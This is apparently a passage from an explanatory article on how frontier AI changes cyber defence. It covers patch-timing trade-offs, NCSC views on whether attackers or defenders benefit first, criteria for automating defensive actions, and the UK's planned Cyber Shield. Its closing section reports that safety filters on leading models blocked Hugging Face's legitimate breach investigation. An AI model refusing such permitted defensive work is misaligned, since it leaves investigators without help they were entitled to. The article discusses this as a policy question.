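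An owner can compare the risk of waiting to test a security fix with the risk of installing it untested. Suppose an internet-facing server with a known flaw has a 0.5% chance of a break-in each day, and a break-in would cost £400,000. Waiting three days to test the fix then costs £6,000 on average. If an untested fix has a 2% chance of causing a £50,000 outage, installing it at once costs £1,000 on average. For a machine deep inside the network with a 0.01% daily chance of a break-in, the same wait costs £120, so the owner should test first. The figures are invented, but the conclusion fits the NCSC's advice to give internet-facing systems priority.

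Owners of unsupported systems get nothing to install from the wave, and fixes for newer versions may expose them further.

### Who gains more from AI

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to benefit first. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, which the NCSC published in September, Chismon starts from a remark by the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political.

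An attacker's agent can tell whether an exploit worked, so it can improve by trial and error. Defenders often lack such clear feedback, because a quiet week may mean that the defences worked or that nobody attacked. A failed attack also usually does the attacker little harm, while a bad firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. According to Martin, Chismon adds that some directors would see little difference between such a mistake and an attack.

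Someone therefore has to approve most defensive actions and answer for them. Chismon suggests judging whether to automate an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. At the water plant, cutting the engineer's remote access is a good candidate for automation on all five criteria, because it affects one connection and anyone can restore it, while letting an agent change the dosing software is a poor one.

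Heaton, who runs a technology consultancy, agrees that AI cannot free up a budget or approve a change, and suggests that a director could sign off the replacement of an unsupported system in an afternoon. Approval can be that quick, but replacing the system can take years.

Chismon's forecast has held up so far. In September, makers were issuing fixes at record rates and nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Chismon and two colleagues reported the marked rise. This supports the forecast only weakly, because their report doesn't measure how much defenders gained over the same period.

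Others expect defenders to do better later. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* describes a near-term advantage for attackers but strong potential for better defences in future. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but clears the brush that makes such fires dangerous.

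The argument in the defenders' favour is that a maker can repair a flaw once and protect every customer who installs the fix. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a month to a set of products, and makers find and fix 2% of the existing flaws each month. The number of flaws will settle at 5,000, because 2% of 5,000 is 100. If AI lets makers fix 20% a month, the number will settle at 500. If AI-written code also doubles the number of new flaws, the total will settle at 1,000, still far below 5,000.

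The disagreement is partly about how long this takes and whether owners install the fixes. Legacy systems receive no fixes, so the number of flaws in them never falls, while AI helps attackers find more of them.

The British government is trying to help defenders benefit from AI sooner. Its planned Cyber Shield would use some agents to find weaknesses and others to detect intruders, contain them and repair the damage, according to Futurescot. Some of this still needs research, including AI that owners can trust to change live systems safely. Neglected systems might benefit more from two simpler parts of the plan: scanning critical British networks and web domains from outside, and blocking known malicious domains nationally. A scan could find a forgotten portal if the scheme covered its owner, but somebody would still have to switch the portal off.

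### Which models defenders can use

Defenders may not have access to the best AI when they need it. Hugging Face had this problem in July, when safety filters on leading American models blocked much of its analysis of the break-in. A filter cannot easily tell an investigator's request from an attacker's, because both can contain real attack code.

Hugging Face's complaint is fair, because most ARTEX attackers seem to use models that do not refuse. But removing the filters for everyone would also give attackers the strongest models, several months before open models match them.

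AI companies have responded by giving approved security users less restricted versions of their models, and Hugging Face later joined OpenAI's programme. This works best for organisations that apply before they are attacked. The water company has no security team to apply, and it cannot wait for approval during a three-hour break-in. It could ask an incident response firm in advance which models the firm is allowed to use.

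Defenders can also keep an open-weight model ready on their own computers. This also means that the evidence, including any stolen credentials, never leaves the organisation. Restricting open-weight models could therefore take a useful tool from defenders, while attackers would keep the copies they had already downloaded.
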